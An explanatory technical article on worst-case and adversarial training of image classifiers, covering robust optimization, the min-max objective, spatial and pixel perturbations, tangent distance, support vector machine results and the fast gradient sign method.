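# Training image classifiers against worst-case shifts, rotations, noise and colour changes

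## What does it mean to train against the worst small change?

Worst-case training aims to make image classifiers reliable on slightly altered pictures, such as copies with a small shift, rotation, colour change or added noise. For each training picture, a search looks for the altered copy on which the classifier currently does worst, and the classifier then learns from that copy. The method comes from robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics about decisions that have to hold up when the data behind them are somewhat wrong. In its best-known form, adversarial training, the altered copy comes from an attack on the current model, most often through tiny changes to individual pixels.

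### Ordinary training

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes (cats, ships, trucks and so on), each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. Here each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full intensity). A classifier is a function f that turns these numbers into one label from a fixed list. The classifiers in this report are mostly neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters, written w below. The network computes a probability for every label and outputs the most probable one.

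Training needs a score for how wrong the network is on a picture x with correct label y. This score is the loss, L(w, x, y). The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss over the n training pictures as small as possible:

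$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(w, x_i, y_i)$$

Only the training pictures enter this average, so a network can do very well on it and still fail on a copy shifted two pixels to the left. A common remedy, random augmentation, is to train on randomly altered copies. These copies then count towards the average, but a rare change that fools the network still has little effect on the average.

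### Robust optimization in a small example

*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) introduces the worst-case idea with a drug company that has 100,000 dollars to spend. The company extracts an active agent from two raw materials. The first costs 100 dollars per kilogram and contains 0.01 grams of the agent, and the second costs 199.90 dollars per kilogram and contains 0.02 grams. A gram of agent therefore costs 10,000 dollars from the first material and 9,995 from the second. The planning problem is a linear program, which means maximizing a linear quantity (profit) under linear limits (budget, labour, storage). The solution is to buy 438.8 kilograms of the second material and none of the first, for a profit of 8,820 dollars.

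Now suppose that the agent content of the second material can be off by 2 percent and that of the first by 0.5 percent. If the second material contains 2 percent less agent than expected, the company makes 2 percent less of the drug. It has already paid for the material, so profit falls by about a fifth, to roughly 6,900 dollars. The robust version of the problem uses the lowest content in each range. At those values, a gram of agent costs about 10,050 dollars from the first material and 10,200 from the second, so the company switches to buying only the first. It can then count on a profit of 8,295 dollars for any content within the ranges, which is 6 percent less than the original plan projected.

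The set of possible data is called the uncertainty set. Robust optimization needs only this set, whereas the older field of stochastic optimization starts from a probability for each possible error, as *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) explains. The guarantee covers only data in the set, so the drug company has no protection against a material that is 3 percent weak. A larger set protects against more errors but, as a rough rule, sacrifices more performance.

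In the drug example, the worst case is obvious. For harder problems, *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) recommends what it calls the adversarial approach. The planner solves the problem for a short list of scenarios, searches for the scenario that breaks the solution most badly, adds it to the list and solves again. Training a neural network against altered pictures follows much the same loop, but it usually searches afresh each time instead of keeping a list.

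### The min-max formula

For a classifier, the uncertain data are the pictures. Each training picture x has a perturbation set S(x), the collection of altered versions that the classifier has to label correctly. Worst-case training replaces the loss on the picture with the highest loss anywhere in that set:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(w, x', y_i)$$

A learning method from 2007 had already applied worst-case reasoning to transformed images. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, wrote the objective for neural networks in essentially this worst-case form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, based their work on a version that averages over the whole population of images instead of a finite training set.

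The inner maximization in the formula keeps the parameters fixed and searches S(x) for the copy with the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to make the average of these highest losses small. Because the maximum is inside the average, every picture gets its own worst change. One photograph may be hardest to classify when it is tilted 20 degrees to the left, and another when it is moved three pixels up.

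The label y stays fixed, so whoever chooses S(x) assumes that no change in it alters what the picture shows. For handwritten digits, a 180-degree rotation would violate this assumption because it turns a 6 into a 9.

Each update of the parameters can change which copy is worst, so training alternates between searching for the worst copy and updating the parameters. Shaham and colleagues note that finding the exact maximum is intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it. One such method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the loss and returns to the perturbation set after each step. If the true maximum loss for a picture is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the correct label has more than half the probability on every allowed copy, and no allowed change can fool the network. A low loss on the worst copy found by an approximate search doesn't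 guarantee this, because the search may have missed a worse one.

### Four kinds of change

A **translation** by (δu, δv) moves the pixel at position (u, v) to (u + δu, v + δv). A **rotation** by an angle θ turns the picture about its centre. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, combine the two, with (0, 0) as the centre of the picture:

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

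Here (u′, v′) is the pixel's new position. The four factors that multiply u and v make up the rotation matrix:

$$R(\theta) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

For CIFAR-10 Engstrom and colleagues allow angles up to 30 degrees either way and shifts up to 3 pixels in each direction.

Rotated pixels rarely land exactly on the grid, so the software has to interpolate, or calculate grid values from nearby pixels. The rotation matrix doesn't specify how to do this. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, which blurs fine detail. For example, a point halfway between a black and a white pixel becomes mid-grey. Nearest-pixel interpolation keeps the contrast but leaves jagged edges. The two methods produce different images at the same angle, so they also produce different perturbation sets. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues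 therefore treat interpolation as part of the transformation in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022).

Rotating a picture also leaves empty corners, and shifting it leaves an empty strip. Engstrom and colleagues fill both with black. When they trained with black borders and tested with mirrored ones, or the reverse, accuracy dropped significantly, so a network can be robust to rotation with one filling and much less so with another. Moving a picture can cause errors even when no content leaves the frame. Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each picture with enough black that nothing could leave, and an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network still classified only 6.6 percent of the pictures correctly under all the shifts and rotations they tried.

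**Additive noise** gives x′ = x + η, where η holds a separate number for every value in the picture. For random noise, these numbers are often drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Such draws can be arbitrarily large, so a worst-case version needs an explicit bound on η.

A **colour change** converts each pixel to hue (an angle on the colour circle, with red at 0 degrees and green at 120), saturation (the distance from grey) and brightness, then adds the same three amounts (δh, δs, δb) at every pixel. Hue wraps round at 360 degrees, while saturation and brightness stop at the ends of their ranges. A hue shift of 120 degrees turns a red bus green, and it is still a bus, but the same shift could make a ripe tomato look unripe.

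### Three parameters or three thousand

The usual bound on additive changes is a norm, a measure of the total size of η. For p of at least 1, the ℓp norm is

$$\|\eta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{j} |\eta_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

When p = 2, the ℓp norm measures ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, it approaches the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. An ℓp ball is the set of all pictures within a fixed distance ε of the original. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Rowe and colleagues set ε to 0.031 for the ℓ∞ norm, so each colour value can change by up to about 3 percent of its range.

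An ℓp ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, whereas shifts and rotations together have three parameters. Engstrom and colleagues could therefore try every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 in all. Trying two values for each dimension of the ball would take 2^3,072 attempts. The ball also contains the average of any two images in it, whereas averaging two rotated copies of an image produces a double exposure rather than another rotated copy.

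A change with small parameters can still change pixel values a lot. For example, suppose a picture has vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Shifting it one pixel to the right, with the pattern continued at the edge, swaps black and white at every pixel. The ℓ∞ distance between the two pictures is 1, the largest possible and about 32 times the limit of 0.031, yet a person would barely notice the difference. A half-pixel shift with bilinear interpolation turns the whole picture a uniform grey.

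The same thing happens, less extremely, with real photographs. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports ℓ∞ distances of at least 0.87 between two photographs, of a dog and a horse, and slightly moved or rotated copies. Rowe and colleagues scaled, rotated and shifted the whole CIFAR-10 test set, and none of the altered pictures fell within the usual ℓp limits.

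Two pictures can also be close in pixels but look different. When Sharif and colleagues changed about 4 percent of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, choosing them to mislead people, participants named the digit correctly only 3 percent of the time. Classifying every image within a fixed pixel distance correctly is therefore a different requirement from classifying slightly rotated images correctly, and a classifier can meet one without meeting the other.

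### Invariance and equivariance

A classifier f is invariant to a transformation T if f(T(x)) = f(x), meaning its answer stays the same when T changes the picture x. A layer g inside the network is equivariant to shifts if g(T(x)) = T(g(x)) when T is a shift, meaning its output moves by the same amount as the picture. Convolutional networks, the standard design in this literature, slide one small filter over the whole picture. Away from the borders, this operation is equivariant to shifts. Averaging its output over all positions would then give an invariant answer.

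Most convolutional networks lose this property in practice, although researchers long assumed they had it, as *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) recounts. Zhang's *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) traces the loss to downsampling, the step that shrinks a layer's output by discarding values at regular intervals. In the extreme case of the striped picture, keeping every second column gives an entirely black result, but shifting the picture by one pixel first makes the result entirely white.

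### Four measures of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under random changes is the probability that it labels a picture correctly after a change drawn at random from the perturbation set. Consistency is the probability that such a change leaves the classifier's answer the same, whether or not that answer is correct. Worst-case accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every change the evaluation tries.

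In a hypothetical test of five pictures, the evaluation tries each original and four copies of it, shifted one pixel left, right, up and down.

| Picture | Answer on the original | Shifted copies with the correct answer | Shifted copies with the same answer as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Dog | Dog | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Ship | Ship | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Horse | Horse | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
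| Frog | Bird | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Clean accuracy is 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. If each of the four shifts is equally likely, accuracy under random changes is 11 out of 20, or 55 percent. Consistency is 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. Worst-case accuracy is 1 out of 5, or 20 percent, because the cat is the only image classified correctly after every shift.

The gap between 55 and 75 comes from the frog, which the classifier wrongly but consistently calls a bird. A classifier that calls everything a cat would be 100 percent consistent, so consistency means little without accuracy. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) reports both. It measures consistency by comparing the answers under two different circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other.

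Measured worst-case accuracy depends on how thorough the search is. If the evaluation had skipped the one shift that makes the classifier get the dog wrong and the one that makes it get the ship wrong, the same classifier would have scored 60 percent. The gaps between clean, random and worst-case accuracy can be even larger on real pictures. Engstrom and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 93 percent, which fell to 61 percent under random shifts and rotations. When they tried all 775 combinations of shift and rotation on each picture, worst-case accuracy was 3 percent.

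## How did worst-case training over shifts and rotations begin?

Worst-case training over shifts and rotations grew out of research on handwritten digits in the 1990s and 2000s. A 7 is still a 7 if the writer places it a little further left, tilts it or uses a thicker pen. Researchers wanted classifiers to recognise digits despite such changes, without needing an example of every digit in every position. Early methods changed how a classifier measures distance, or added altered copies to its training data. *Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007) turned the task into a search for the altered copy that the classifier handles worst, an approach that works for almost any kind of transformation.

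### Digits that move a little

A simple digit classifier stores thousands of labelled examples and gives a new picture the label of the nearest one. If "nearest" means the smallest pixel-by-pixel difference, the result can be wrong. In *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, Simard, Le Cun and Denker show a 9 that is closer by this measure to a stored 4 than to a stored 9, although a slight rotation and a change of line thickness would make the two 9s match.

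Simard and colleagues' remedy, tangent distance, lets both pictures move a little before comparing them. A picture of 16 by 16 pixels is a point in a space with 256 dimensions, and as the picture rotates or shifts, the point traces a curve. The curve bends a lot. When a 3 moves upward, for example, a pixel near the top goes from black to white three times as the strokes pass over it. The shortest distance between two such curves is hard to find because the search has many false minima. They therefore replaced each curve with its tangent, the straight line that touches it at the original picture. With several transformations, the tangent is a flat surface instead of a line, and the distance between two such surfaces can be found by solving a small system of linear equations.

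The team used seven transformations, including shifts, rotation, scaling and line thickness. Tangent distance misclassified 2.6 percent of 2,007 digits from US mail envelopes, compared with 5.9 percent for plain pixel distance and 3.3 percent for the team's best neural network. Team members who labelled the same digits by hand got 2.5 percent wrong.

A tangent stays close to its curve only near the starting point. In one demonstration, the distance between a digit and its shifted copy stayed very small up to about two pixels. *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* (Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, 1998) also describes tangent propagation, a version for neural networks that adds a penalty during training if the network's output changes as the picture starts to move along its tangent. The penalty doesn't depend on what happens further along the curve.

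Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1996), in *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines*, used altered copies of training examples instead of tangents. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, the training examples that lie at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side. The method trains a machine once, applies transformations such as small shifts to its support vectors, and trains again with these altered copies, called "virtual" support vectors, included. In 2002, a version of the method reached the lowest error then reported on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits.

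Virtual support vectors cover only the copies someone chose in advance. Adding more copies takes a lot of computation, since five settings for each of four transformations give 625 combinations per support vector. Teo and colleagues also note that it isn't clear what objective the two-stage procedure minimizes.

### From a list of copies to a whole set

In 2003 Graepel and Herbrich, in *Invariant Pattern Recognition by Semidefinite Programming Machines*, asked a linear classifier to label every point on a picture's transformation path correctly. For rotation, this means one condition for each angle θ, so there are infinitely many conditions. To make the problem solvable, they approximated the path with a polynomial in θ. If the polynomial is quadratic, the classifier's score along the path is also a quadratic, a + bθ + cθ², with the sign chosen so that a positive score is correct. The score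 never drops below zero exactly when the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b/2 \\ b/2 & c \end{pmatrix}$$

is positive semidefinite, which for a two-by-two matrix means that a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and 4ac ≥ b². With a = b = c = 1 the condition holds. With b = 3 instead it fails, and the score does go negative, reaching −1.25 at θ = −1.5. A semidefinite program is an optimization problem with matrix conditions of this kind, and standard software can solve it. A polynomial of twice the degree restricts the requirement to a limited range of angles.

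The solution also identifies the angle at which each important training picture is hardest to classify, even if the training set has no copy at that angle. Graepel and Herbrich tested the method on all 45 pairs of digits, with 50 training sets of 20 pictures for each pair. It did better than an ordinary support vector machine and slightly better than virtual support vectors, though they caution that the slight advantage could come from how the virtual support vector method selects its examples. The matrix condition is exact only for a single transformation parameter. With rotation and shifts together, it is stricter than necessary and can exclude good classifiers. The method also took a lot of computation to combine with kernels, which are similarity functions that allow a support vector machine to draw curved boundaries.

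Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, made the worst case explicit for a different change, the loss of input features such as dead pixels in a camera. They describe a game in which one player chooses a linear classifier and the other deletes up to K pixels from each picture to harm its classification the most. The second player's best move is easy to find because pixel j, with value xⱼ and weight wⱼ, adds y·wⱼ·xⱼ to the score for the correct label y, which is +1 or −1. The player therefore deletes the K pixels with the largest contributions. In one MNIST example, deleting 50 pixels made a 5 look as much like a 3 as possible.

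Globerson and Roweis tested their classifier on twelve difficult pairs of MNIST digits, randomly deleting up to 150 of the 784 pixels in each test picture. Its error rose less than that of an ordinary support vector machine. However, the optimization problem had a variable for every pixel of every training picture, which Teo and colleagues estimated would mean about ten million variables for the whole of MNIST. There was also no obvious way to use kernels.

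In a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008), Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis point out that all these approaches give each training picture a set of virtual pictures and require the classifier to keep the whole set on the correct side of its boundary. This set is the perturbation set.

### A worst-case cost for any transformation

Teo and colleagues start with a model that gives every label y a score F(x, y) for picture x and outputs the label with the highest score. The score is linear in the model's weights w, with F(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of features. The features may depend on the pixels in a complicated way.

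A cost Δ(y, ŷ, T) states how bad it is to answer ŷ when the correct label is y and the picture has undergone transformation T. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The worst-case cost is the highest cost under any allowed transformation:

$$C(x, y) = \sup_{T}\ \Delta\big(y,\ \hat{y}(T(x)),\ T\big)$$

The symbol sup stands for supremum, which is the maximum when there are finitely many transformations and the lowest upper limit otherwise. With a cost of 0 or 1, C changes only in jumps, so a small adjustment to the weights usually gives no sign of progress. Teo and colleagues therefore minimize a smoother quantity that is never below C:

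$$\ell(w, x, y) = \sup_{T,\,y'}\ \Big\{\Gamma(y, y')\,\big[F(T(x), y') - F(T(x), y)\big] + \Delta(y, y', T)\Big\}$$

The bracket measures how far label y′ is ahead of the correct label on the transformed picture. Γ is a non-negative factor that can weight some mistakes more than others, and was 1 in their experiments. Suppose a tilted 7 scores 2.0 as a 7 and 1.5 as a 1. The classifier is right, but the loss for this copy is 1.5 − 2.0 + 1 = 0.5 because the correct label leads by only 0.5 instead of the required 1. If the two scores are swapped, the loss rises to 1.5, above the penalty of 1 for the wrong answer.

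The same reasoning shows that the loss is always an upper bound. Let y* be the classifier's answer on the copy produced by the transformation with the highest cost. Since y* received the highest score on that copy, the bracket can't be negative, so the loss is at least Δ.

The loss is also convex in w, so any local minimum is the lowest value the loss can take. For a fixed transformation and a fixed label y′, T(x) is a fixed picture, so the expression in the braces is linear in w plus a constant. If there is only one weight, its graph is a straight line. The supremum at each point is the height of the highest line. Halfway between two values of w, each line's height is the average of its heights at the two ends, and neither of those is above the supremum at that end. The supremum at the midpoint is therefore no higher than the average of the suprema at the two ends, as convexity requires.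 For example, the lines 1 − w and 2w − 1 give a V shape with its only minimum at w = 2/3.

The argument holds however T changes the input, so T can be a rotation, a shift or an edit to an email, and it doesn't need a polynomial approximation. The method only needs a procedure that finds the worst transformation for the current model.

### Search, add and solve again

The main algorithm in *Convex Learning with Invariances* begins with all weights at zero and an empty list for each training picture. It then repeats these steps:

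1. For a training picture, find the transformation and wrong label that give the highest value in the braces.
2. If this value is more than a small tolerance above the highest value already on the picture's list, add the pair to the list.
3. After an addition, solve the optimization problem again with only the listed pairs.
4. Move to the next picture, and stop when a full pass adds nothing.

Gorissen and colleagues recommend this loop for robust optimization in general, and here the breaking scenario is a transformed digit. The lists stay short because most copies never become the worst one. The number of steps needed to reach a precision ε grows no faster than 1/ε². The loop can handle an infinite set of transformations as long as the search in the first step works, but that search can be hard when the set is large.

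Teo and colleagues also describe a version without lists. It takes one training picture at a time, finds the transformation that gives the highest loss under the current weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss, as in neural network training.

### The test on MNIST

The experiment used only 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 training samples per digit, because knowledge about transformations should help most when data are scarce. The twenty transformations were shifts of 1 and 2 pixels, rotations of 10 degrees either way, scaling by 15 percent up or down, and shearing (slanting the picture) along either axis. Each transformation can be paired with nine wrong labels, so a computer can try all 180 combinations for each picture.

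Teo and colleagues compared three support vector machines with the same type of kernel:

| Machine | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original digits only | Highest error |
| Virtual samples | Originals and all their transformed copies | Much lower error, most support vectors |
| Worst-case | Originals, with the worst copies added during training | Similar gain, about half as many support vectors as with virtual samples |

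A support vector machine with a kernel compares each new picture with all of its support vectors, so halving their number roughly halves the work of classification. The worst-case method had little or no advantage in accuracy on the standard MNIST test pictures. These pictures were not transformed, so the test does not show which machine had the higher worst-case accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues later found that, for deep networks, training on the worst of ten random copies gave higher worst-case accuracy than ordinary random augmentation.

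A second experiment, on spam, used a set of possible changes too large to list in advance. Senders could multiply the counts of up to ten words in an email by factors between 0.5 and 8. Sorting the words by their effect on the score is enough to find the worst change. Average accuracy rose from 74.75 percent with ordinary training to 83.71 percent with worst-case training.

### When a 6 becomes a 9

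A classifier that ignored every rotation couldn't tell a 6 from a 9. Simard and colleagues had already given this as a reason to prefer a distance that allows only small rotations. To deal with this problem, Teo and colleagues let the set of allowed transformations depend on the picture and its label, so a mirror image may be acceptable for a 0 or an 8 but not for a 2. They also let the penalty Δ for a mistake depend on the transformation. For example, the penalty might be 1 for a mistake on a 6 tilted by 10 degrees, but only 0.1 if the 6 is tilted by 80 degrees.

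Lowering the cost doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose an upside-down 6 scores 2 as a 9 and −1 as a 6, and the cost of calling it a 9 is zero. With Γ = 1, the loss is still 2 − (−1) + 0 = 3, so training would push the classifier to call it a 6. The zero cost only removes the requirement that the score for 6 exceed the score for 9 by at least 1. The set of transformations therefore has to exclude rotations that change the label. In the MNIST experiment, the cost was the same for every transformation, and the limit of 10 degrees kept the labels valid.

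### Robustness as a penalty on the weights

When the changes are additive and the classifier is linear, a formula gives the worst case, so no search is needed. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b, where b is a constant. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct. The hinge loss used in support vector machines is max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once the margin reaches 1.

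Adding a change η to the picture turns the margin into m + y(w·η). The loss is highest when the margin is lowest, so the task is to make y(w·η) as negative as possible for an η whose ℓp norm is at most ε. The dual norm of w is the largest value that w·η can take when η has norm at most 1. It equals the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, which makes ℓ1 the dual of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 its own dual. The lowest possible margin is therefore m − ε‖w‖_q, and

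$$\max_{\|\eta\|_p \le \varepsilon}\ \max\big(0,\ 1 - y(w\cdot(x+\eta)+b)\big) = \max\big(0,\ 1 - m + \varepsilon\|w\|_q\big)$$

Take w = (3, 4), a margin of 1.5 and ε = 0.1. Without any change, the loss is zero.

- For the **ℓ∞ ball**, the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7. The worst change moves both pixel values by 0.1 in the harmful direction and lowers the margin by 0.7. The new margin is 0.8 and the loss is 0.2.
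- For the **ℓ2 ball**, the dual norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The worst change moves the two values by 0.06 and 0.08 and lowers the margin by 0.5. The new margin is exactly 1 and the loss is still 0.

Larger weights make the classifier more vulnerable, so worst-case training favours small ones. Regularization also favours small weights by adding a penalty on their size to the training loss, usually to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. The two differ here because ε‖w‖_q is inside the hinge loss. An example with a margin of 3 has zero loss with or without the attack, while an ordinary penalty always applies.

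Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the match becomes exact if all training examples share one budget c for their changes:

$$\max_{\sum_i \|\eta_i\|_p \le c}\ \sum_i \max\big(0,\ 1 - y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\eta_i)+b)\big) = \sum_i \max(0,\ 1 - m_i) + c\,\|w\|_q$$

The right-hand side is the objective of a regularized support vector machine. The usual version squares the norm, which only changes the value of c that gives the same classifier. The theorem assumes that no linear boundary classifies all the training examples correctly. At least one example then has a negative margin, and using the whole budget on it raises the total loss by c‖w‖_q. No other way of dividing the budget raises the total loss more, because a change of size r never raises an example's loss by more than r‖w‖_q.

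For example, suppose three training examples have margins of 1.2, 0.9 and −0.2 under the weights (3, 4). Their losses are 0, 0.1 and 1.2, or 1.3 in total. A shared ℓ2 budget of 0.1 raises the total to 1.8. If each example has its own budget of 0.1, as in the min-max formula for images, the losses are 0.3, 0.6 and 1.7, or 2.6 in total. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too conservative for ordinary noise, since they allow every example to change in the worst way at once.

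The result is weaker with kernels. Some kernels, including the common Gaussian kernel, always make the training data separable, and then the penalty gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The theorem also limits the size of changes in the features φ(x) instead of the pixels. An appendix to the 2009 paper equated the two kinds of limit for certain kernels, but Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi found a counterexample in *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines"* (2013). The main theorems don't depend on the appendix result.

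### Rotations and deep networks

The theorem needs the same symmetric set of additive changes for every example. A rotation or shift produces a pixel difference T(x) − x that depends on the picture, and adding the opposite difference usually doesn't produce a rotated or shifted picture. For example, a circular shift by one pixel swaps the pixels of a two-pixel picture. With weights w = (3, 4), this leaves the score of (0.5, 0.5) unchanged, raises that of (1, 0) from 3 to 4 and lowers that of (0, 1) from 4 to 3. A penalty that depends only on the weights would be the same for all three pictures, so it can't match the effect of the shift.

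Using an ℓ∞ ball large enough to contain the rotated copies doesn't help either. Its radius would often need to be close to 1, and a radius of 0.5 is already enough to turn any picture uniformly grey.

In a deep network the score isn't linear in the pixels, so w·η no longer gives the effect of a change. For a very small change, the gradient of the score at the picture can replace w, but the gradient differs from picture to picture. For a small rotation, this gives the approximation behind tangent propagation, in which the output changes by roughly the angle times its rate of change along the tangent. At 30 degrees the approximation can be far off, so training needs to search over angles.

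The convexity proof also fails for deep networks, because their scores aren't linear in their weights. Worst-case training of neural networks, as in the work of Shaham and colleagues, is therefore not guaranteed to find the best classifier.

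## How does adversarial training use the same formula?

An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Researchers first looked for the smallest alteration that would do this, then trained networks on the altered pictures. They only later recognised this procedure as robust optimization, which uses the same min-max formula.

### The smallest change that fools a network

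Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, chose a wrong label l for a picture x and looked for the smallest change η that would produce it:

$$\min_{\eta}\ \|\eta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\eta) = l, \quad x+\eta \in [0,1]^d$$

The second condition keeps all d values of the picture in the valid range. The exact solution is hard to compute, so they used a general-purpose optimizer to minimize c‖η‖ + L(w, x + η, l), adjusting the weight c to find a small change that produced the wrong label. This worked for every network and picture they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, labelled varied photographs "ostrich" after hardly visible alterations. Some altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

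Random noise did much less damage than adversarial changes. For one small MNIST network, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel caused errors on every training picture, while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused none. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in small pockets that random sampling rarely hits. They criticised random augmentation on similar grounds, because it draws its changes from the same distribution throughout training, whatever the network currently gets wrong.

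They instead kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it, and mixed it into the training data. An MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2 percent. Networks of the same size had errors of about 1.6 percent with a penalty on large weights and 1.3 percent with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The improvement appeared only when they also altered the outputs of the network's internal layers.

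### One step along the sign of the gradient

The optimizer was too slow to run at every training update. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a formula that needs only one gradient. For a small change η, the loss is approximately linear:

$$L(w, x+\eta, y) \approx L(w, x, y) + \sum_j g_j\,\eta_j, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(w, x, y)$$

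Each gj measures how fast the loss rises as value j of the picture rises. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, every ηj can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, regardless of the others. The product gjηj is therefore largest when ηj has the same sign as gj and the full size ε, which gives

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \sum_j g_j\,\eta_j = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. If a picture has three values, the gradient is (2, −3, 6) and ε = 0.1, then the step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). It raises the approximate loss by 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.1.

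The ℓ1 norm appears here, as in the support vector machine formula, because it is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smooth loss, the step is the exact worst case. With ε = 0.25, the step raised a logistic regression classifier's error on the digits 3 and 7 from 1.6 to 99 percent.

Many tiny changes to a picture can add up to a large change in the loss. Suppose the gradient has size 0.01 at each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, and ε is 0.031. The FGSM step raises the approximate loss by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.95. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most contributions cancel and the approximate loss typically changes by only about 0.02.

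Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of this attack as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that explanation. It reports that pictures and their FGSM-altered copies lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The attack can be effective even if the explanation is wrong.

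Goodfellow and colleagues trained the network by giving equal weight to the loss on each original picture and the loss on its FGSM copy. They recomputed the copies as the network changed. On MNIST, this reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. With training on random noise of the same maximum size, the error was 86.2 or 90.4 percent, depending on the type of noise. Adversarial training also reduced the error on unaltered digits from 0.94 to 0.84 percent before further tuning.

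### Adversarial training as robust optimization

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban recognised in 2015 that these procedures were approximate robust optimization. Their algorithm repeatedly moves each training picture to the point in its perturbation set with the highest loss under the linear approximation, then adjusts the parameters once to reduce the loss on the moved pictures. Unlike Goodfellow and colleagues' mixture, it doesn't use the original pictures directly in the parameter update. Shaham and colleagues expected training to take about twice as long as usual, because every update needs a second pass through the network.

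The best step depends on the norm. For the gradient (2, −3, 6) and a radius of 0.1, the three sets they compared give:

| Perturbation set | Step with the highest approximate loss | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 1.1 |
| ℓ2 ball | (0.029, −0.043, 0.086) | 0.7 |
| ℓ1 ball | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0.6 |

The ℓ∞ step changes every value by the same amount, the ℓ2 step moves in the direction of the gradient, and the ℓ1 step applies the whole change to the most sensitive value. The ordinary network misclassified some MNIST digits after a change to a single pixel.

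To test the method, Shaham and colleagues made 1,203 adversarial examples from MNIST and 1,712 from CIFAR-10, using a normally trained network and all three kinds of step. They kept only examples that this network got wrong, so its accuracy on them is zero.

| Training | MNIST test pictures | MNIST adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 test pictures | CIFAR-10 adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
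| Ordinary | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| ℓ1 ball | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| ℓ2 ball | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| ℓ∞ ball | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

Training with the ℓ∞ ball gave the best result in every column, and all three versions slightly improved clean accuracy. The adversarial examples in the table targeted the ordinary network, but an attacker would target the new one. Shaham and colleagues also ran FGSM on each new network and found it harder to fool than the ordinary one.

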